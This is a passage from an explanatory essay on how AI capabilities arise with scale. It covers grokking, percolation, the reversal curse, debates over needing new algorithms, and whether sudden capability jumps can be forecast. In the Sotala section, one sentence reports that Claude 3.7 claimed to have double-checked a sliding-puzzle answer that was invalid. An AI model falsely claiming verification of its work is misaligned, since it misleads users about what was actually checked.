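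Suppose an ability appears after 400,000 training steps in a small model, 200,000 in a medium one and 100,000 in a large one. If every run stops at 143,000 steps, as Pythia's do, only the large model will have it. The finished models will show a jump between the medium and large models, even though longer training might have given all three the ability.

The random timing also makes such a jump hard to interpret. If only one model is trained at each size, a medium-sized model could fail by chance where most others of its size would succeed, so repeating the series could move the jump. Over many runs, the share of models with the ability should rise more smoothly with size than any single series suggests.

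To find out what changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first snapshot that could do a task with the one before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one recovered most of the missing performance. Evidently, the rest of the network was almost ready, and the earlier snapshot mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right tokens.

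They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which each output depended on whether three of 16 input bits contained an odd number of 1s. A network that has found two of the three bits still does no better than guessing, since the third bit can change the answer either way. Its error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time it found all three bits for an output. When the network was told which bits mattered, it learned almost immediately. But with 32 bits and a moderate number of them relevant to each output, it never learned the task, so a plateau does not always end in a jump within a feasible amount of training.

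### Percolation

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of when a jump in capability should occur. They trained a small language model on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity could have properties only from its own class, and the training text included only some of the valid pairs of entity and property.

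The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, it went from almost always wrong to perfect at choosing which subjects, verbs and objects fit together. Soon afterwards, it improved at other tasks, such as unscrambling sentences. Lubana and colleagues argue that abilities can arrive together because they depend on the same structure.

Learning which descriptions fit which entities took longer, and they explain the delay with percolation, the mathematics of when scattered links join up into a large network. Draw a dot for each entity and each property, and a line between any two that the model has seen together. If the text mentions a man walking, a tall man and a tall lawyer, a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walking". The model can then infer that lawyers walk, without having read about one who does. With only a few lines the dots form small, separate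 clusters. A large cluster begins to form when the number of lines reaches roughly

√(number of entities × number of properties)

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 400. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the threshold. In the experiments, adding properties delayed the transition, and Lubana and colleagues report that their theory predicts this delay.

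The theory predicts that the change starts suddenly but then proceeds gradually, because the large cluster grows continuously once the threshold is passed. The model behaved similarly. Its score for matching entities with descriptions levelled off at about 15%, then climbed to 30 to 35% by the end of training. Memorised pairs could have raised the score to 20% at most, so the model must have been inferring new ones. A forecaster looking only at the plateau would have missed the change, but could have extrapolated from the start of the climb.

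### What two-way inference would need

Two-way inference could arrive the way grokking does only if the network could store each fact more efficiently as one unified record than as two separate ones. Extending the argument of Varma and colleagues can make this comparison explicit, though they didn't test it on facts of this kind.

Let c be the weight needed to store one record. Let S be the number of facts that the training text states in one order only, and D the number that it states in both. Let G be the cost of the machinery for reversing facts, which has to represent that "wife of" and "husband of" are inverses and connect a name the model reads with the same name when it predicts it. Then

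cost of duplicated storage = c × S + 2c × D

cost of unified storage = G + c × S + c × D

Unified storage takes less space when c × D is greater than G. If the machinery takes as much space as a million records, unified storage saves space only when the text states more than a million facts in both orders. S cancels out, so the number of facts stated in only one order makes no difference.

G may not be fixed either. If every name needs its own connection between its two representations, and each connection takes as much weight as three records, unified storage saves weight only for names with more than three two-order facts. Famous people would easily have that many, but most people in the training data would not.

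Even if unified storage requires smaller weights overall, the model still has to use it for new facts. The comparison with modular addition is weakest here. A network that knows the rule for addition can calculate a sum it has never seen, but no rule can supply the name of Mary Stone's husband, so the model has to store it. If the text gives the fact in only one order, a one-way record requires weights as large as a unified one does, so weight decay doesn't favor either. The network would need to have become so reliant on unified storage that it stored new facts that way by default. Percolation doesn't explain how this would happen, because it can establish that Mary Stone is the kind of person who could have a husband but not who he is.

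The evidence is mixed. GPT-3's training text must have contained many facts in both orders, yet the model still couldn't reverse new ones. The threshold may be much higher than its training data reached, or unified storage may be more efficient but too hard for training to find. But Wang and Sun's success with single-symbol entities shows that training can sometimes find a general solution, and their failure with two-token names suggests that the difficulty of connecting names is the main obstacle.

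Researchers could test for a phase change by saving snapshots of a model during pretraining, fine-tuning each one on invented facts stated in one order, and testing it on the reverse order. If the model had acquired unified storage, it should begin to pass this test for all kinds of facts at around the same snapshot. Researchers would need several runs, since Baherwani's results suggest that one model could fail by chance.

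### Small models and artificial tasks

A fair objection is that the clearest jumps come from tiny networks doing artificial tasks. Modular addition, for example, has one compact solution, and the network trains on nothing else. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on there being no solutions between memorising and the general rule. In language, they expect many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. A model could then move through a series of partial solutions, so its scores would rise gradually.

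The long delay in grokking also depends on the experimental setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it had first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other methods that don't use neural networks. These results show that delayed generalisation can occur outside transformers and modular arithmetic, but not that it is common in the training of large language models.

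Induction heads are the best reply, because they form in models trained on ordinary text and cause a visible change in the overall loss. But the jump may be less sharp in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, published in June 2026, tracked three models with about a billion parameters each. In the models trained on a dataset called DCLM, induction heads and another attention pattern formed at different times, with one needing 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other. One formed gradually and the other abruptly, and induction was apparently the gradual one. Olsson's account of a single event in which everything changes together therefore doesn't describe every model.

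Other work on larger models supports the idea that abilities are built from parts, but does not show that they arrive suddenly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that skills reached fixed levels of accuracy in much the same order, even across model families trained on different data. This is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, since two skills can appear in the same order even if the timing of each varies. The consistent order also suggests that a missing capability would be more likely to appear after its components than at an arbitrary moment.

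The strongest evidence from controlled training still concerns narrow skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. Continual learning probably depends on too many skills to arrive in one jump. Two-way inference is a better candidate, because it could depend on a single mechanism that works for every fact, as the induction circuit works for every token.

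## The case for a new algorithm

Next-token training may not teach a model to reverse facts, which would explain GPT-3's flat scores on reversed questions. If so, a larger model or a longer training run would fail too. Some researchers make the same argument about much broader abilities, such as building up new knowledge or handling unfamiliar problems. They disagree about which ability is missing, and therefore about what kind of algorithm would supply it.

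### Learning that changes the weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models get their abilities mainly by imitating text. Their training text describes what people did in a vast number of situations, and the models do something similar in a new one. He thinks the human brain instead relies on reinforcement learning and on planning with a model of the world. He expects someone to eventually build an AI that learns this way, which he calls brain-like AGI.

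Steven Byrnes expects a new algorithm to give AI the ability to create knowledge in an open-ended way. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. Byrnes doubts that the models would do the same, because their weights stay fixed and a context window can't hold thousands of years of new ideas that build on each other.

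Byrnes gives a more precise version of this argument in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose developers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the book. In a transformer, information moves up through a fixed number of layers but not back down. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If working out each unfamiliar concept takes ten layers, a 60-layer network runs out of layers after six concepts in a chain. An ordinary model avoids this problem because its weights already encode what a matrix is, and a student avoids it because her brain changes as she studies.

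A commenter replied that writing removes the limit. When a model writes down a conclusion, the words re-enter the network at the bottom layer, so the next step can start from a good explanation of a matrix instead of from scratch. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more text of the same kind. They disagree mainly about whether any text could explain a deep new idea to a model within a single pass through its layers. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning might teach models to write such text, though inefficiently, and that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra.

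Nobody has run this experiment. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games shows that a model can work out new rules and use them without changing its weights, but the rules of a ten-minute game don't build on each other in long chains the way the concepts of linear algebra do.

Developers could instead keep training a model on its own work. Byrnes doubts that this would help, and the simplest version of it clearly wouldn't. Language models choose each token at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the choice, so that

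chance of choosing an option ∝ (the model's probability for it)^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1, its outputs match these probabilities, so training it on a very large number of them changes nothing. At a temperature of 0.5, it produces the first answer 69% of the time. If it then learns to match those outputs and repeats the process, its confidence in the first answer rises to 84% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing about which answer is right.

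A better version would let the model think for a while and train it only on its conclusions. Byrnes says this might work a little, but he expects the model to absorb its own mistakes and build more on top of them. A commenter objected that the conclusions could come from experiments or from work that people had reviewed. This is a good objection, because an experiment can show that the model is wrong. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana in which a second network turns new information directly into weight changes. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. If Doc-to-LoRA turned out to be enough, continual learning would still have come from a new training method, though a less radical one than he expects.

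Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* suggests looking for a new algorithm in training signals, the errors or rewards that determine what a system learns. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored these signals. Evolution probably gave the brain many specialised ones.

In the 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau, because they can keep improving in some respects while never matching people in others. He also said that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can now do, and that he doesn't know whether some of the remaining gaps will soon close. He still expects open-ended knowledge creation to need a paradigm that continually updates the weights.

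### Stored patterns and new problems

François Chollet, who created the benchmarks that ARC Prize runs, describes a language model as an "interpolative database" in his textbook, Deep Learning with Python. He says training stores millions of small programs, such as one for sorting a list and one for writing like a pirate, and a prompt retrieves and blends them. He thinks trained models inherently lack the ability to write a new program for a situation unlike any in their training data.

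In one of Chollet's examples, ChatGPT said for a few months after its release that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The version of this trick question with equal weights is common on the internet, and the model repeated the usual answer without taking the numbers into account. Chollet has pointed out such problems since 2017, and he writes that models four or five orders of magnitude larger have made no progress on them.

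The claim of no progress is hard to defend in late 2026, since models do well even on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. He also claims that transformers trained on sums interpolate and never learn the exact rule. Nanda and colleagues' small network did learn an exact rule, but it only had to add numbers below 113, which is much easier than carrying digits in sums of any length.

Chollet may still have been right that adding parameters wouldn't supply the missing ability. When GPT-6 Astra works on an unfamiliar game, it uses written reasoning, notes and code to assemble something like a new program. The models he criticised mostly answered without doing this.

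In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, Kaj Sotala (2025) argues from everyday failures. He gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 claimed to have double-checked an answer in which pieces vanished and reappeared, and four other models made illegal diagonal moves. But when he began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the correct 15-move solution.

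In another test, Claude helped plot a story about federal agents investigating a hospital. It suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors to get in, although their own authority would have been enough. Sotala thinks models apply a familiar template without checking whether it fits. A general intelligence would have to notice when a problem is new and work from its details.

Sotala says he won't change his mind if later models pass these particular tests, because developers could easily train for them. That is fair for published examples, but it makes his argument hard to refute. He would reconsider, however, if generalisation once again improved with model size at the rate it used to. He was writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, which he considered disappointing.

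After readers responded, he quickly lowered his estimate of the chance that reasoning models would not change the overall picture from about 70% to at most 30%. One commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved the puzzle by writing a search program. The same commenter had tried it by hand using only text, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. Some of the models' trouble may therefore come from having to do a spatial task in text.

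### Prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, objects to what models learn to predict. A model that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to account for every leaf on a windblown tree, even if only the car passing in front of it matters. Most of that detail is unpredictable, so much of the training signal concerns things the model can't learn.

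In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed predicting a summary of the future instead. One network, the encoder E, turns the present scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor P, tries to get from the first list to the second, given an action a:

error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

Because the system also learns the encoder, it can discard the leaves and keep the car's position. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same summary, so training needs an extra rule that keeps the summaries informative.

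LeCun wants to use this kind of predictor for planning. With it, a system could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, without predicting each result in full detail.

His argument is strongest for video and robots. People write down only what they think matters, so text already leaves out most irrelevant detail, and the argument gives less reason to doubt that language models could do office work. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo notes on his blog, antirez, that some well-known scientists have started companies to pursue alternatives such as world models. He thinks many very different architectures could probably reach AGI, and that language models might do so without a new paradigm. If he is right, the success of a world model would not show that language models needed replacing.

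### From a flat line to a faulty method

Chollet argues that if models grow enormously and an ability doesn't improve, the training method must be at fault. This inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone thinks a method is as likely never to produce an ability as to produce it somewhere in the next eight orders of magnitude of scale, with each order equally likely. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models across a 500-fold range of sizes, which covers 2.7 of the eight orders. If the method eventually works, the chance of not seeing the ability in that range is 5.3/8, or 66%. If it never works, the chance is 100%. Not seeing the ability therefore raises the probability that the method is at fault from 50% to only 60%. Not seeing it across five orders of magnitude would raise the probability to 73%.

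The inference is much stronger when there is an explanation for the failure and a method that fixes it. For two-way inference, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to one-way weight updates, and Kitouni and colleagues succeeded with a different training objective. But Wang and Sun's standard transformers learned reversal in one artificial setting, so it would be too strong to say that the current method can't do it. Sotala's examples have neither a controlled comparison nor a precise mechanism behind them.

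Small-scale results have misled researchers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to relatively small models and concluded that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla work in 2022 found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the two recipes are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan tested and that Chinchilla's is more efficient at larger scales, so researchers comparing them only in that range would have seen no reason to switch.

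The same risk applies to new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could make small models worse and large ones better, so a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models might discard it. When small models show no improvement, the old method may still produce the ability at larger scale, and a new method may produce it sooner.

### What the transformer added

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the most important algorithmic innovation behind today's language models. Before it, many language models were LSTMs. An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly.

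Gundlach and colleagues measured what this was worth by training both kinds of model at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They use a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. If it is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the computing power to match the old one. The gain can depend on scale. Suppose that, above the unavoidable minimum, the two errors fall with computing power C as

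old method: error = a/C^α    new method: error = b/C^β

Setting the errors equal and solving for how much less computing the new method needs gives

gain = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing.

For most of the changes since 2017 that they tested, the exponents were nearly equal. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they were not. At one level of performance the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a better level 29 times. Extending the curves to the computing power of 2023 gives the following breakdown, with shares on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply:

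| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Most of the progress in this estimate therefore comes from one invention. The 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, though, and small errors in the exponents would change it a lot. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more thoroughly than LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used historical results from 230 models and credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain. That was about 20% of the progress they measured over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60-fold to the same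 paper.)

The benefits of an invention this large may arrive as years of smooth improvement rather than an obvious break in the trend. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, its gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything else. A graph of efficiency relative to LSTMs therefore shows steady exponential progress, while a graph relative to earlier transformers could be flat.

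Compute-equivalent gains are limited as evidence for missing capabilities. They measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same error, which assumes that the old method could get there with enough compute. The transformer shows that a new algorithm can cut the compute needed by a factor of hundreds, but not that LSTMs would have lacked some ability at any scale. Still, a capability that needs hundreds of times more compute may be unavailable in practice.

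### What training on written reasoning added

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a better example of an ability that had been slow to emerge with scale. Earlier models could write out their reasoning when asked, but had learned to do this mainly by imitating people. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learned to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

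A model that reasons in writing can spend more computation on a harder question by writing more. Making a network larger, by contrast, adds the same amount of computation to every token, whether the question is easy or hard.

The break was clear on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize reported in December 2024 that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, then scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and the model used far more computing power per answer, so not all of the gain came from a new general ability. Still, a new training method raised the score far more within months than larger models had in four years.

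The effect on average performance was smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer cost much more. With pretraining compute growing 4.1-fold a year, developers would have needed about 20 months to get the same benefit from scale. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster around this period, but they don't appear to have jumped.

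Sanfilippo objects to treating reasoning models as a different kind of system, writing that their architecture is unchanged. He accuses some former critics of using chain of thought as an excuse for having been wrong about language models. He is right about the architecture, but a new training method is also an algorithmic innovation. The new method did not fix everything at once. In a test that Sotala quotes, o1 repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy within one conversation, even after its opponent encouraged it to try something else.

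### Finding the next algorithm

Even if AGI needs new algorithms, they might arrive regularly. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer's release, and o1 came out about seven years after the transformer. Some people at AI companies expect continual learning to come soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic would benefit from people believing this, and people could disagree about whether a solution is "satisfying".

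*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes, summaries and longer contexts will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027 without any new algorithm. It also describes a remaining weakness, which is that the model Kimi K2.5 brings up an irrelevant note about an apple whenever the note is in its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* instead argues that recent research has brought learning through weight updates closer than people assume.

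Gundlach and colleagues' results give less reason to expect a steady supply of inventions. They think progress comes from rare architectural changes separated by long periods of refinement. The gains from small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the gains from each change they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over their LSTM, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. However, their study leaves out most work on data, and Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining now comes mostly from data.

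AI might speed up the search. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models can complete software tasks that take professionals a full day, and that Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code. The share of code is weak evidence about the pace of invention, since writing code is only one part of research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is more relevant because it's based on results, but people disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

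Faster coding also doesn't shorten the large training runs. Suppose a new algorithm takes six months of programming and six months of large-scale tests. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the tests will remain necessary, because the most valuable innovations may look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. AI could shorten the testing by predicting which small-scale results will hold up, but it would need to be good at judging research ideas as well as carrying them out.

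There is little evidence on that kind of judgement, though METR's failure to get a useful AI evaluation design from any model is discouraging. Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Models have since done impressive work on open mathematical problems, but solving a problem that people have already posed is different from inventing the concepts for a new field. A new learning algorithm could require either kind of work. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning combined ideas that researchers already had, and current models may be able to find more combinations like it. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would probably require more new concepts than that.

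## Whether sudden gains are real and can be foreseen

Sometimes several sizes of model score close to zero on a test and the next size does well. Gradualists and people who expect a phase change disagree about whether a more sensitive test would have found the ability building up in the smaller models. If so, forecasters using that test would have had some warning.

### Abilities that small models lack

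Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these graphs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, across several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the 13-billion-parameter model did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters.

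The size at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the ability. On 14 tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many parameters did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

One of their examples is a reason for caution about concluding that the reversal curse needs a new algorithm. Word in Context tests whether a model can judge if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or left-to-right prediction might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Yet PaLM, which also predicts text from left to right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training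 compute. Kitouni and colleagues also blame left-to-right prediction for the reversal curse, but they have better evidence. The failure disappeared when they changed the training objective, whereas GPT-3's developers were guessing.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument uses the same multiplication that produced the S-curve earlier. For a ten-token answer, if the errors on its tokens are independent:

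| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady improvement from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the errors aren't independent, but the calculation roughly matches their results.

They tested it by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they counted the edits needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote many more questions and found that even the smallest model got more of them entirely right than chance would predict.

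They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, where other researchers had already labelled the sudden gains by hand. Over 92% of those gains appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. (It would help to know what share of all BIG-Bench results used these two rules, since the 92% would be unremarkable if that share was 90%.) They also created a jump on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly as they grew, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

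Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this a year earlier. On six tests, small models gave the correct answers increasing probability while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it doesn't let anyone predict the model size at which scores will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are mirages, and they don't rule out real ones in language models.

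A jump caused by scoring can still matter to users. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, so a model that goes from getting 35% of account numbers entirely right to getting 90% has become much more useful, even if its error per digit fell smoothly. But a forecaster tracking the error per digit could have predicted the jump, so it counts as gradual improvement under the test used here to tell the routes apart.

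### Thresholds in training loss

Some jumps remain after researchers change the scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested snapshots from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of them improved from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about nine), and then their scores climbed gradually. The four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; a similar exam in Chinese; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

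Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. Size therefore seems to matter mainly because larger models reach a lower loss, and a small model trained for longer should gain the ability at the same loss as a large one. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models. The larger of these learned two recall skills from fewer examples, but every size learned each skill at about the same loss, roughly 0.065 for one and just over 0.1 for the other.

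To check whether scoring had caused the thresholds, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, while a model that gives 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others averages 1.02. The second model could improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Before the threshold, the models that Du and colleagues trained did no better than 0.75.

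This complicates one result against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they used the Brier score, but some of that smooth improvement may have come from larger models being less overconfident.

A loss threshold is much more useful after some model has crossed it than before, because scaling laws can then predict when other models will reach the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models that all stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks, and those scores gave no sign that improvement would begin at a loss of 2.2. That threshold applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, since losses measured on different texts aren't comparable.

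### Two groups of outcomes

Baherwani and colleagues found that chance affects when a model learns an ability, so a jump between two model sizes may be partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this with far more training runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The 200 runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

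This could easily mislead someone who trains only one model at each size. Suppose, for example, that the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A series of five models then has a 57% chance of showing a clean jump, with only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The jump could come at any of four places, and in a second series it would often come somewhere else.

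The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring method can't explain them. Each model either learned the general method or didn't, and only the odds of learning it changed smoothly.

They found something similar in real language models, though the experiment was less natural. They erased the final layers of Qwen2.5 models, retrained them on news mixed with MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random seeds. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 25% or higher. The models that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so most of this jump comes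 from learning the exam's format rather than its subjects.

Some models really are too small to learn a given task. In the addition experiment, no one-layer model succeeded, however wide it was, and good runs first appeared at three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. But Zhao and colleagues found that the minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an ability may require a much smaller model than the one in which it first appears in a published series.

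Scoring doesn't explain the reversal curse either, since Berglund and colleagues found no improvement with size even on a continuous measure. GPT-3's loss might still have been too high for the ability to appear, as with the small models that Du and colleagues trained, or its training method might never have produced the ability. The twelve failed runs are only weak evidence against bad luck, because the three at each size started from the same pretrained model, and a different pretraining run might have learned something else.

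### Warning signs inside the network

Even a real jump might be predictable if something inside the network changes first, as it did in the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. A progress measure tracks how much of a mechanism has formed in a network before the mechanism works.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when 30 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, would learn induction by recording when each formed the copying head that induction needs. The order in which the models formed this head almost exactly matched the order in which they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. This typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of the training run.

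Howe then tried to make his own method fail. He built an artificial language in which the copying head was useful by itself, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The head formed in all ten, so relying on it alone gave a false alarm every time. A rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is a single-author preprint on small models, but it illustrates how a component that an ability needs may form for some other reason, and the ability may never follow.

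Progress measures also require researchers to know how the ability works. They usually learn this by analyzing a network that already has it, so the method is best at predicting when a new model will acquire an ability that an earlier one had. No such measure exists for two-way inference in large language models. If Wang and Sun are right about duplicated storage, researchers could check whether the record a model uses to read a name is becoming connected to the one it uses to predict that name.

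### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a method that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Fine-tuning a model on a task lets it beat chance at a higher loss than it otherwise could, and more fine-tuning examples move the jump further forward. Researchers can therefore fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, see how the jump moves, and extrapolate to where it would be with almost no fine-tuning. They describe the scores by

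score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is how steeply scores rise after the jump. E is the loss at which the rise begins, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit the constants to the fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

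To test this, they made forecasts from snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the correct loss. They then removed the best snapshots to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column gives these results as time, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

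| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 12 months |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9× | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9× | 5 months |

A year's notice would be valuable to a developer or a regulator, but the forecasts are less precise than an error of 0.1 in loss suggests. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, or 4.6 times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 is a factor of about 2.8 in model size. The factor is smaller for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow. Checking the forecast would require a much larger model trained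 on the same data, and nobody has done this.

The lead is also short compared with what is possible once a jump has happened. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but these were tasks on which the smaller models already scored above chance. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the model already had.

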